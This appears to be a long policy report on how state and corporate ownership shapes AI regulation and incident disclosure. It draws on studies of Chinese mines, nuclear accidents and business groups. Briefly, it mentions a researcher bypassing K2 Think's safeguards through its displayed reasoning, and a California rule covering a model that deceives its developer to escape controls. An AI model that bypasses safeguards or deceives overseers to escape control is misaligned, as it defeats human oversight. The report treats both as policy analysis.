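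India may soon join the governments that own part of a developer they regulate. Tech Policy Press cites reports that the government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer, in return for public support.

### Proposals for US government stakes

The US government regulates AI companies lightly and has no known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2026, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed that the public own part of such companies.

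On June 5, Trump described a plan under which the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher). He told reporters the same day that such a partnership would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). White House officials had reportedly discussed the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares, and a fund would pass some of the returns to American households.

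OpenAI's talks about giving the government a 5% stake were at an early stage in July and came as political pressure on the company grew, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026). Altman suggested that all the leading AI companies give the same share (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Anthropic had held no such talks with the White House, according to a source cited in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

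A 5% gift could leave OpenAI's other shareholders better off. If strict new rules would cut the company's value by a quarter, giving away 5% would roughly pay for itself by making those rules 20 percentage points less likely, since 20% of 25% is 5%. No public report shows that OpenAI made this calculation, and Altman has presented the idea as a way to share the gains from AI. But the company would benefit from softer regulation whatever its motive for the gift.

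The government's incentives also depend on whether one company gives it shares or all of them do. If the government owned part of OpenAI alone, it would gain when OpenAI beat its rivals and might treat those rivals more harshly. If it owned 5% of every leading developer, it would have less reason to favor one over another, but it would lose money from any safety rule that lowered the value of the industry.

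Sen. Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, would go much further by imposing a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in AI-related gross receipts, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*. Large companies that combine AI with other businesses would have to split them, so a conglomerate such as Alphabet could not keep its AI work inside the parent. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, presents this as a way for the public to slow AI down.

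The commission's votes could make it an unusually strong safety overseer, because it could object to a release before a developer broke any law. But the bill's dividend would create political pressure against such objections. A 5% annual payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or a little more than $1,000 for each American. If the payout rate stayed the same, a safety order that cut the value of AI companies by 20% would also cut each person's payment by about $200. Voters would notice a smaller check more readily than a prevented accident, and they would complain to the politicians who choose the commission.

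The administration's position has remained vague. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake but prefers "pre-distribution" to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. In an interview published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading labs. Asked about taking shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By then, no donation had taken place and Sanders's bill had not become law.

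Trump supported the idea by saying that the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel had made it about $60 billion. That is less than 1% of what the federal government spends in a year, so the money alone should hardly affect how it regulates. But a president who presents the gain as an achievement has a personal reason to keep it from shrinking. In the same interview, Trump repeated his opposition to AI regulation and threatened OpenAI with penalties if its agents breached government websites. He took both positions while the government owned no shares in OpenAI, so it would be difficult to tell later whether a stake had made the government more lenient.

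### How Chinese local governments steer companies without owning them

In China, too, government leniency toward AI companies does not depend on owning shares in them. Cheng and Lim describe how local governments use money as a regulatory tool. Beijing sets the goals, and cities and provinces offer subsidies, tax relief, land and cheap electricity to companies that pursue them. Shenzhen, for example, set aside up to 500 million yuan a year (about $69 million) to develop and train AI models. Guizhou, a cool province with plenty of hydropower, used cheap electricity and land to attract Tencent's and Alibaba's data centers.

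Local officials gain from these companies' success much as shareholders would, because their superiors judge them partly on economic growth and technological progress. A city with successful AI projects also has a better chance of becoming a national pilot zone, which can bring more freedom and funding.

Cheng and Lim also find that local governments delay or relax rules for companies they want to attract. In 2022 Wuhan allowed Baidu to run driverless taxis commercially, although China had no national law on liability for autonomous vehicles. Baidu had more than 400 of them in the city by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian, renewing doubts about safety and insurance. In Shenzhen, the delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in 2021 and received formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. JD.com tested delivery drones across Shaanxi province in 2017 with the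 provincial government's support, and the national regulator made the project an official pilot a year later.

The state owns no shares in Baidu or JD.com, according to Cheng and Lim's table, so the cases show that officials can have strong reasons for leniency even without state ownership. They are not evidence that the leniency caused harm. There was no national liability law for Wuhan to enforce, and a single collision is weak evidence of whether the taxis were more dangerous than human drivers. Trials in a limited area can also help a regulator learn which rules it needs.

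Companies maintain these relationships by hiring retired officials and sponsoring events that make local leaders look good. Cheng and Lim cite a study of 6,541 yearly company records from 2007 to 2018, which found that Chinese companies spent more on entertainment and donations when a new local leader took office. Some founders also influence the rules. Baidu's Robin Li used a seat in a national advisory body to propose policies that would speed up the commercial use of self-driving cars, and Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of China's legislature.

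These examples mostly concern cars and drones, which need a city's permission to use its streets and airspace. A chatbot is available nationwide, and the central government controls its registration. Local leniency therefore probably affects how companies deploy AI in the physical world more than whether they may release a language model.

### US pressure on Anthropic

A government can control a developer without owning it. In 2026, the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and excluded the company from some government work.

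In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models over concerns about their safeguards, PYMNTS reported. The order took effect on June 12, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government believed someone had found a way to bypass the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version, but gave no details. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. The Cairo Review concludes that officials, cloud providers and the company improvised the decision because no law settled who had the authority to stop a release.

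Public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud division had alerted officials to the problem. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so a shareholder will not always protect a company from regulators, even when an investigation could lower the value of its stake. But Amazon also supplies Anthropic's models to its customers and had reason to fear blame if someone misused them.

After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon used a different power and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills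 Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two measures affected safety in opposite ways. The export controls stopped the use of models that officials thought were too easy to misuse, though their evidence remains secret. The Pentagon punished a developer over restrictions it had adopted for safety reasons. Government power over a developer, whether it comes from shares, contracts or export law, is therefore not the same as safety oversight.

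Private ownership makes it easier to see and challenge government pressure on a developer to lower its standards, though it does not prevent such pressure. Anthropic had directors and investors with a reason to resist, and it could take the government to court. If the head of a state-owned lab objected to an order, outsiders might never learn of the dispute.

Private developers can evidently appeal through politics too, even when they are in open conflict with the government, as Anthropic was. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dinner with Trump on September 27, two days after the court ruling, and Trump said afterwards that Amodei's views on safety differed from how the media portrayed them.

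### How to separate owning from regulating

The standard remedy is for one ministry or agency to hold the shares and a separate regulator, with its own powers, to enforce the rules. The *OECD Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, last revised in 2024, advise governments to separate these roles and to hold state companies to the same laws as private ones. The guidelines are not binding, and China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do not belong to the OECD.

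China already separates ownership from regulation on paper. Since 2003 a special commission has held the central government's shares in its industrial companies, while environmental agencies enforce pollution rules. Eaton and Kostka's argument is about companies under that arrangement. Separate offices do little if the company outranks the regulator and both answer to the same leaders. In Saudi Arabia, formally separating Humain from the data authority would change little while the crown prince chaired both.

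Tech Policy Press published a more detailed proposal for AI in July 2026. A separate public fund would hold any state stake, and the ministries that regulate or buy AI would not help manage it. The fund's voting rights would be limited or suspended, and any directors it appointed would have a narrow financial task. The developer would get no exemptions from liability or safety rules, no special treatment under competition law, no preference in government contracts and no automatic rescue. If the state had supported a developer, it could also require the company to deposit its safety documents with a third party, so that they would survive a bankruptcy.

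Holding only non-voting shares would make it harder for officials to use the stake to interfere with a model's answers. But the government's fund would still lose money when a regulator delayed a profitable model, and politicians would still see the loss. The fund also couldn't block a dangerous release from inside the company, as Sanders wants his commission to be able to do. A government therefore has to choose between limiting political interference and keeping votes that could serve safety or undermine it.

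A ban on exemptions also works only if developers face binding rules. The US executive order of June 2026 made it voluntary for developers to give the government early access to their models. A developer with public shareholders could receive no special treatment and still face few binding safety requirements. Even under strict laws, a regulator could favor a developer through choices that no ban covers, such as how many inspectors to send or whether to accept a doubtful test result.

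Teodoro and Konisky suggest remedies that address the causes of poor compliance, including subsidies, better incentives for regulators and more openness about violations. For AI, openness may be the most practical. If a regulator had to publish its inspections and penalties for every developer, outsiders could compare how it treated state-owned and private ones. Governments that want to protect a national champion have little reason to publish these records, so the requirement would probably have to come from a legislature or from foreign customers.

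### Predictions for outside oversight

A government will probably impose fewer costly safety measures, such as fines, delays and forced withdrawals, on an AI developer it controls than on a private developer with similar models. Confidence in this is moderate, around 75%. The main evidence is the overlap of powers in the Gulf and the experience of China's central companies and the American weapons plants. The American pollution figures are weaker evidence because they show a clear difference only in fines. An independent regulator with a record of acting against other state companies would be a good reason to expect stricter treatment, as would a scandal that made leniency politically damaging.

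A nonvoting stake of 5% or less will probably not make much difference to how strictly a government regulates a developer (low confidence, around 60%). The United States and China both have stronger reasons to favor or restrain AI companies than the income from a few shares. This prediction could be wrong if leaders treat the value of the shares as a measure of their own success, as Trump did with Intel. The best evidence would come from a government that bought shares in one developer but not in its close competitors. Researchers could then compare how often it delayed, fined or investigated each company before and after the purchase.

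## Incident disclosure by state-owned firms and state-backed AI developers

A regulator can act only on the failures it knows about, and it often depends on the company to report them. News of an AI model's failure can reach the company's owner, a regulator or the public. The owner can pay for repairs or dismiss the managers. A regulator can order changes. The public, which here includes customers, investors and outside researchers, can stop using the model, sue, or look for the same fault in other models.

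Ownership affects how far these audiences overlap. Securities law in most large markets requires a listed company to tell all investors about a serious problem at the same time, so it cannot easily tell its shareholders in private. A company with a single owner can report privately to that owner. For example, the head of TII can tell an official in Abu Dhabi about a failure without anyone else hearing of it. If the owner also regulates the company, as in the Gulf, two of the three audiences are the same people.

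Reporting an incident only to the owner can still improve safety, because the owner can have the fault repaired. But other developers with the same fault don't learn about it, and outsiders cannot check whether it was repaired. Managers may also hide bad news from the owner, especially if the owner would punish them for it.

### Financial news and political events

Economists have studied financial disclosure far more than accident disclosure. *What Determines Corporate Transparency?* (Bushman, Piotroski and Smith, 2004) compares how much outsiders can learn about listed companies in different countries. It combines many measures into two. The first, financial transparency, covers how much financial information companies disclose, how quickly they disclose it, and how well analysts and the media spread it. The second covers disclosures that help investors hold directors to account.

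Financial transparency was lower in countries where the state owned more companies and banks. This finding compares countries, so it does not show that state-owned companies disclose less than private ones in the same country. A government that owns many companies may also control the press, which would make private companies less transparent too.

A study within China comes closer to showing why companies stay silent. *Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Information* (Piotroski, Wong and Zhang, 2015) examined share prices from 1993 to 2011 around national congresses of the Communist Party and promotions of senior provincial politicians. Bad news about local companies is especially damaging to politicians at these times because it can hurt their careers and spoil a display of success.

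Nobody can observe withheld news directly, so the three researchers looked for its effect on share prices. Suppose a company has a little bad news every month, each piece worth a 1% fall in its share price. If it publishes the news as it arrives, the price slips six times in six months. If it waits until a congress is over, the price falls by about 6% at once. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of returns is, separates the two patterns:

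skewness = average of (return − average return)³ ÷ (standard deviation of returns)³

Cubing keeps the minus sign on a fall and gives large falls much more weight than small ones, so a single crash makes the result strongly negative.

Companies in the affected provinces had fewer share-price crashes before the events and more afterwards, as would be expected if bad news had been delayed. The pattern was strongest in the three months before an event, among companies with closer political connections, and in provinces where factions and cronyism dominated politics. Newspapers also published fewer articles about the companies before the events. Other ways officials might have supported share prices before a congress would not explain this drop in coverage.

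Piotroski and colleagues counted every listed company in a province as affiliated with that province's politicians, whether or not the state owned shares in it, so their study is evidence about political influence more than about ownership. They also point out that silence can backfire, because investors who notice it may assume the worst. Investor suspicion is a weak check on TII or Humain, which have no traded shares.

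A company may not need to hide bad news if censors suppress it. *Protecting the Giant Pandas* examined Chinese newspaper coverage of tunnelling, in which a controlling owner moves value out of a company for its own benefit. Censors restricted such news about state-owned companies, large employers and large taxpayers. When reports did appear, share prices fell and trading increased, so investors had not already known the news. A private company as large as Tencent could receive similar protection because it employs many people and pays a lot of tax.

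The next Chinese Communist Party congress is due in 2027. If the pattern holds for AI, Chinese developers and newspapers are likely to publish less bad news about AI models in the three months before it and more in the months after.

### Concealed accidents in Chinese coal mines

Share prices are only indirect evidence of concealment. Yang, Krul and Sims (2022), in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, collected 180 cases in which someone hid a Chinese mining accident or understated its death toll. They searched official investigation reports, court judgments and a news archive, and confirmed 70 of the cases in at least two of these sources. The accidents killed 1,053 people.

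In 85% of cases the mine tried to hide the whole accident, and in the rest it admitted the accident but reported too few deaths. The accidents with underreported deaths killed 13.3 people on average, compared with 4.5 for those the mine tried to hide completely, probably because a mine cannot easily hide a disaster that dozens of families know about.

China sorts accidents into four classes, mostly by reported deaths, and higher levels of government investigate the higher classes. In 25 of the 27 undercounted cases, the false figure moved the accident down exactly one class. In 2013, an explosion at Babao, a state-owned mine in Jilin province, killed 36 workers, but the first report gave 29. A reported toll of 30 would have brought in investigators from the State Council, China's cabinet.

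Families of the dead often helped mine managers in return for money, and local officials were clearly involved in 30 of the 180 cases.

| Deaths | Level that investigates | Concealed cases | Cases involving officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | County | 74 | 7% |
| 3 to 9 | Prefecture | 74 | 16% |
| 10 to 29 | Province | 27 | 33% |
| 30 or more | State Council | 5 | 80% |

Officials have more to lose from a large accident, which would explain the rising share. But investigators also examine large accidents more thoroughly, so they may simply discover more of the officials who helped. The 80% figure is based on only five accidents.

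Officials had a reason to help, because their pay and promotion depended partly on meeting the central government's targets for fewer deaths. Raymond Fisman, who studied the targets, said in an interview with the American Economic Association that many provinces reported exactly as many deaths as their target allowed, or slightly fewer. The figures did not cluster this way through the third quarter, so officials seem to have adjusted them at the end of the year.

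This casts some doubt on the benefits of the "no safety, no promotion" rules. Part of the 86% fall in deaths that Fisman and Wang found at connected companies could reflect less reporting, since those companies could more easily get help from officials. But concealment is unlikely to explain the whole national improvement, because the official death rate per ton fell by about 98% between 2001 and 2019.

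The money that mine owners paid shows how much they feared an honest report. After an accident killed three miners at the Baiyun mine in Hunan in 2013, the owner offered each family 1.3 million yuan, about 680,000 more than the national standard. The families would receive the last 300,000 yuan in two payments, after one month and after five, if the secret held. The owner was thus willing to spend about 2 million yuan extra on silence. For an owner who cares only about money, concealment pays if:

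cost of an honest report > price of silence + chance of exposure × penalty for concealment

If concealing a mine accident costs 2 million yuan and carries a 50% chance of exposure and a 3 million yuan penalty, the expected cost of concealment is 3.5 million. The company then saves money by hiding the accident whenever an honest report would cost more than that, for example through lost production. The law provides for prison sentences and heavy fines, but among 80 exposed cases with official reports, authorities closed or suspended the mine in only 11%. If the state covers its company's fines, the company's penalty is smaller still.

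The study does not show whether state mines conceal more accidents than private ones, because Yang and colleagues recorded the size of each mine but not its owner. Small mines accounted for 72% of the cases and large mines, which state companies often run, for 19%. These shares do not show which group conceals more often, because nobody knows how many accidents each group had in total and the data include only concealments that were later discovered. The Babao case shows that state ownership does not prevent concealment, and the officials' involvement shows that one part of a government may hide an accident from another.

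AI developers would often find it easier to keep incidents quiet than mine owners do, because harm from AI is harder to notice than a death and a developer may need only a few employees to stay silent. If a government set its AI companies a target for fewer reported incidents, it could expect the bunching that Fisman describes but would be less likely to notice it.

### Windscale and Kyshtym

Two nuclear accidents in the fall of 1957 show how states handled failures at their own plants. On October 10, workers at Windscale, in northwest England, discovered a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. The state's Atomic Energy Authority owned the reactor. The government soon banned milk sales from about 500 square kilometers of farmland because of radioactive iodine, so it could not have kept the accident secret.

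The British government, which owned the Windscale reactors through the Atomic Energy Authority, quickly learned the details of the 1957 fire there. William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb and sat on the authority's board, chaired an inquiry that finished its report on October 26. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the report and published a shorter account. Britain wanted the United States to share nuclear technology, and Macmillan feared that the details would help opponents of sharing in Congress. The full report came out in 1988.

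The Soviet government did not confirm the 1957 explosion at its Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals until 1989. On September 29, 1957, the cooling of a tank of radioactive waste failed, and the tank exploded. Over the next two years, the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the area without telling them why. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the plant's own town did not appear on maps. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, revealed the accident in a British magazine in 1976.

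Foreign governments did not disclose the accident either. The CIA had known of an accident at the site for years but kept its reports secret until 1977. When Medvedev's article appeared, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. A government that discovers a rival's AI accident might also stay silent, to protect its spies or the reputation of its own industry.

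Both plants served weapons programs, so military secrecy may explain the concealment better than state ownership does. Private owners have hidden nuclear problems too. Tokyo Electric Power, then a private company, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants. The British case shows that a democratic government can disclose an accident and still withhold its causes, which other operators most need to know. The equivalent for AI would be announcing that a model failed without saying how.

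### Who must report AI incidents

Laws on AI incidents mostly serve the regulator. The table gives the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of similarly large models | The state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
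| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers that find illegal content or illegal use | The responsible authorities | None fixed |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators, after a sufficiently serious incident | The provincial internet regulator, in most cases | 4 hours in most cases |

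California and New York shorten their incident-reporting deadlines to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code's signatories must update their reports every four weeks and submit a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares the safety practices of nine developers.

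California and the EU code define reportable incidents differently. In California, developers must report an incident if theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk leads to harm. They must also report if, outside a test designed to provoke this, a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. A theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone therefore need not be reported in California, but the EU code covers it.

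Someone at the developer must decide whether a model's deception clearly raises catastrophic risk. The developer therefore has a choice like the one Babao's managers had, but there is no death count that others could check its decision against. New York's deadline starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so deliberately slowing an investigation is less useful for delaying disclosure.

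China's reporting deadlines are the shortest, but its cybersecurity measures concern networks and data. A leak of more than a million people's personal data would count as a reportable incident, but a model deceiving its developer probably would not unless it also damaged a network. The generative AI measures, in force since 2023, focus on content that Chinese law forbids, so a provider has a clearer duty to report a politically illegal answer than a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused.

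Size thresholds also leave out some state-owned developers. The number of operations in a model's main training run is roughly:

6 × parameters × tokens of training text

TII trained Falcon 180B, its largest published Falcon model, with 180 billion parameters (essentially the model's weights) on 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of words). That training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 4% of California's threshold and 38% of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 7% of California's threshold and 68% of the EU's. Later models may be larger.

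None of these rules gives the public a right to read individual reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will instead publish an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. Saudi Arabia requires companies, including Humain, to report serious leaks of personal data to its data and AI authority, whose chairman also chairs Humain. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates has a known law that requires developers to report dangerous behavior by a model.

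### What state-owned and state-backed developers publish

TII, G42, Humain, Sber, China Telecom's AI unit and Z.ai are not known to have publicly reported any serious safety incident involving their own models. All six have published technical documents about at least one model, and some have published work on safety.

| Developer | Model documentation | Safety publications |
|---|---|---|
| TII | Papers and model cards for Falcon | No safety framework known |
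| G42 | Papers on Jais, an Arabic model, and on K2 Think | A safety framework, published in 2025 |
| Humain | A paper on an early version of its Arabic model, ALLaM | None known |
| Sber | A paper on its GigaChat models | A catalogue of security threats to AI systems |
| China Telecom | Technical reports on its TeleChat models | Tools for testing models' safeguards |
| Z.ai | Technical reports on its GLM models | No safety framework |

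TII, G42 and Z.ai all promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Only G42 is known to have done so. Its framework covers biological threats and cyberattacks, which suggests that a developer with close ties to a ruling family can still publish such a document. The other developers' documents mostly explain how they built a model and how well it performs.

The lack of incident reports does not prove concealment, especially since most of these developers have fewer users and less capable models than OpenAI. Failures that outsiders discover are more informative, because they are known to have occurred and been detected.

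G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released the K2 Think model in September 2025, and their technical report included tests of how well it resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards. Within hours of the release, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI bypassed them by using the reasoning that the model displayed to users. The public learned of the weakness from the researcher. The developers' test results gave a general idea of the risk but did not describe this failure.

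In October 2019 the newspaper Kommersant reported that someone was selling data about card customers of Sber, then called Sberbank. After the report, the bank publicly confirmed a leak affecting 200 people, and within days it raised the figure to about 5,000. Russia's central bank was both its regulator and its majority owner at the time. The case shows that a listed state company may correct its own figures under scrutiny.

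Private Chinese developers have also said little publicly about incidents. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories that anyone on the internet could access. DeepSeek secured it quickly after Wiz reported it, but is not known to have published its own account of the incident. DeepSeek had no state investors at the time, so operating in China may affect disclosure more than state ownership does.

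Z.ai is somewhat more open than other Chinese developers despite its state investors. Unlike DeepSeek and Alibaba, it answered the Future of Life Institute's questions about its safety practices, and the institute credits it with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. But Z.ai has no clear channel for employees to report concerns. Because it is listed in Hong Kong, it must disclose news that would significantly affect its share price, which would include a major scandal but not most near misses.

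Private ownership in the United States does not guarantee good disclosure either. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, although California law can require it to do so. Anthropic does have written procedures for identifying incidents and reporting them to authorities. Both companies regularly publish accounts of criminals and spies who misused their models. These reports are useful, but they often cover misuse by others that the company caught, which is easier to publish than the company's own mistakes.

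### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-funded research institute that develops its own models, is the clearest exception. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing severe AI risks, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, and a technical report applying the framework to leading Chinese and foreign models. The report set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. It could not rule out that models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

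The laboratory published these results even though such findings are unwelcome to a government that promotes its AI industry. State funding therefore does not by itself stop a developer from publicly discussing dangerous abilities.

The laboratory, however, has different incentives from a commercial developer. Its researchers gain standing by publishing, and a worrying result can help them win attention and funds. China also wants a voice in international talks on AI safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a network launched in February 2025 that includes the laboratory and represents China in these talks. The network did not appear set up to test models itself, so China relied on members that tested them.

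Some of those members test for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, while others look for answers that harm China's image. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. More importantly, the laboratory has published test results about what models might do, rather than incident reports, and no public case shows how it would handle a serious failure of its own.

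### Predictions for incident disclosure

A majority state-owned developer will usually tell senior officials about a serious failure before it tells the public (moderate confidence, around 80%). The state, as owner, can demand information at any time, and the British government had a full report on the 1957 Windscale reactor fire within weeks. The prediction is least reliable for failures that outsiders are unlikely to notice, because managers who fear for their careers can hide those from the state too. It would also be wrong if a journalist or researcher discovered the problem first.

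A majority state-owned developer will probably file fewer formal incident reports with a regulator than a private developer with similar models and numbers of users (low confidence, around 65%). The state-owned developer can settle matters informally with officials, and Gulf developers have few known duties to report. The mining study supports the idea that officials help to hide failures, but it provides no comparison between owners. Short reporting deadlines, protection for employees who report problems, and a regulator outside the owner's control could reverse the expected difference.

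A majority state-owned developer will publish fewer accounts of its own failures than a comparable private one (moderate confidence, around 80%). The developers above have no known incident reports, which fits this prediction but is weak evidence because they differ from the leading American companies in size, country and capability. I would expect more disclosure from a developer that has foreign customers who demand openness or is listed on a strict stock exchange.

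A small state stake will probably change little about what a developer discloses to any of the three audiences (around 70%), since political influence and censorship in China also affect companies without state shareholders. DeepSeek took its first state money in June 2026. If outsiders find another fault as serious as the open database, comparing DeepSeek's response with the one in January 2025 would test this prediction.

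## Money, reputation and control inside business groups

A private parent company can influence an AI developer as strongly as a state can, because it too appoints the managers and sets the budget. Alphabet can fund AI research from advertising revenue, and SpaceX can fund it from satellite internet subscriptions, without first persuading a bank to lend. Economists call this movement of money between businesses with the same owner an internal capital market.

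### How headquarters divides the money

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, explains why an internal capital market can work better than borrowing. Headquarters controls all of a group's businesses, so it can take cash from a weak one and give it to a stronger one, which Stein calls "winner-picking". A bank can refuse to lend to the weak business, but it cannot redirect that business's cash.

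Suppose a company has $100 million to divide between phones and AI. The phone business would turn $50 million into $52 million, while the AI business would earn 20% on whatever it received. An equal split would return $112 million, but giving everything to AI would return $120 million. Headquarters can therefore create $8 million of value without raising outside money. Stein's model also implies that headquarters may allocate money better when it oversees a few related projects, which are easier to compare.

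Winner-picking is less helpful to safety work, because headquarters needs some estimate of what each project will earn. Unlike a team that improves advertising, a team that searches a model for dangerous behavior usually can't provide one, for the reasons Holmstrom and Milgrom give about tasks that are hard to measure.

Headquarters can also subsidize weak divisions at the expense of strong ones. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000), division heads lobby the chief executive instead of running their businesses. The head of a weak division gives up less by lobbying, since an extra hour of work there earns little. The chief executive must then offer these managers something to keep them cooperative. An executive who owned the whole company might pay them in cash, but one who works for outside shareholders may prefer to give them larger investment budgets.

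Safety teams earn no revenue, and most are poorly placed to lobby for a share of the group's money. Lobbying works only for people with access to the chief executive and something to bargain with. A few famous researchers who could move to a rival have both, but most safety staff have neither. The head of a large advertising or cloud business will usually have more of each.

### Support for weaker companies

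If groups share risk among their members, a member's profits should be steadier than those of a similar independent company. *Business Groups and Risk Sharing around the World* (Khanna and Yafeh, 2005) found substantial evidence of this in Japan, South Korea and Thailand but little elsewhere. The working-paper version (Yafeh and Khanna) covers twelve emerging markets as well as Japan, and reports very little smoothing of profits in India. Weak courts and undeveloped financial markets do not explain the pattern, since neither was correlated with how much risk the groups shared.

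Indian groups nevertheless help members in trouble. Their companies often lend to one another, and the loans usually go to the financially weaker ones. They probably do this partly to prevent a default that would hurt the others. After the first bankruptcy in an Indian group, the surviving companies obtained less outside finance, invested less, earned lower profits and became more likely to go bankrupt. A slump or bad family management, rather than the first bankruptcy, could have caused some of these problems.

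The two findings are consistent if Indian groups ignore ordinary ups and downs but act when a failure threatens the whole group. This is called propping, which means moving value into a company to keep it alive. A parent that behaved this way would rescue its AI developer from collapse but might not protect the developer's safety budget in an ordinary bad year.

Business groups also differ too much for one finding to cover them all. *Business Groups in Emerging Markets* (Khanna and Yafeh, 2007) classifies them partly by vertical integration, meaning how far their companies work in industries that supply one another. AI developers inside conglomerates are often highly integrated in this way. The parent provides chips and data centers and uses the finished model in its search engine, phones or cloud service, so it has a large interest in when the model is ready.

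### Taking money out

Controlling owners can also drain a company through tunnelling. Suppose a family controls two companies and is entitled to 10% of one's profits and 50% of the other's. If it moves $100 from the first to the second, it loses $10 and gains $50. The family still gains if much of the money is lost in the transfer, as long as more than $20 arrives.

Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, in *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, looked for such transfers in about 18,600 yearly records of Indian companies from 1989 to 1999. They first predicted what each company should have earned in a given year:

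predicted profit = company's assets × average return on assets in its industry

When good industry conditions raised predicted profit by one rupee, reported profit rose by about 1.05 rupees in independent companies but only about 0.75 in group companies. The shortfall was largest where directors held few shares. Bertrand and colleagues used low shareholding by directors as a sign that the controlling family had little claim to the profits.

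Some of the missing money seemed to reappear in other companies in the group. An average group company's profit rose by 0.011 rupees when the rest of its group was due to earn an extra rupee. The average group had about fifteen companies, so this accounts for roughly 61% of the shortfall. The rest may have been wasted or gone to private holding companies outside the data. The transfers appeared in one-off gains and losses rather than ordinary operating profits.

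Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, dispute this result. They note that the database had deleted companies that later failed, and they use more than 47,000 records for the same years. They also argue that group companies more often make complicated products, while many independent ones resell finished goods. When demand rises, a manufacturer must spend more on production than a reseller does, so its profit rises by less even if nobody takes any money. These corrections reversed the original finding, and most groups did not appear to expropriate outside shareholders, though a minority did.

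The argument about production costs explains a company's own profit shortfall better than it explains why other group members earned more at the same time. But the deleted companies and gaps in the ownership data could have distorted both results, so it is unsafe to assume that groups routinely take profits from their members.

Tunnelling, in which a controlling shareholder takes money out of a company at the expense of its outside shareholders, does not apply to Google DeepMind because Alphabet owns all of it. In AI, most of the money has so far moved the other way, from older businesses into developers that lose money. Safety could suffer later if a parent took so much cash out of an AI subsidiary with outside shareholders that the subsidiary could not afford to test its models properly.

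### When a parent pays for a precaution

These studies suggest two opposed effects on safety, which a simple condition can combine. Let *d* be the amount by which a precaution lowers the chance of an accident, *L* the developer's own loss from the accident, and *R* the loss to the parent's other businesses. Let *C* be the precaution's cost and *r* the return that the parent could earn on its best alternative. The parent gains from paying if:

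d × (L + R) > C × (1 + r)

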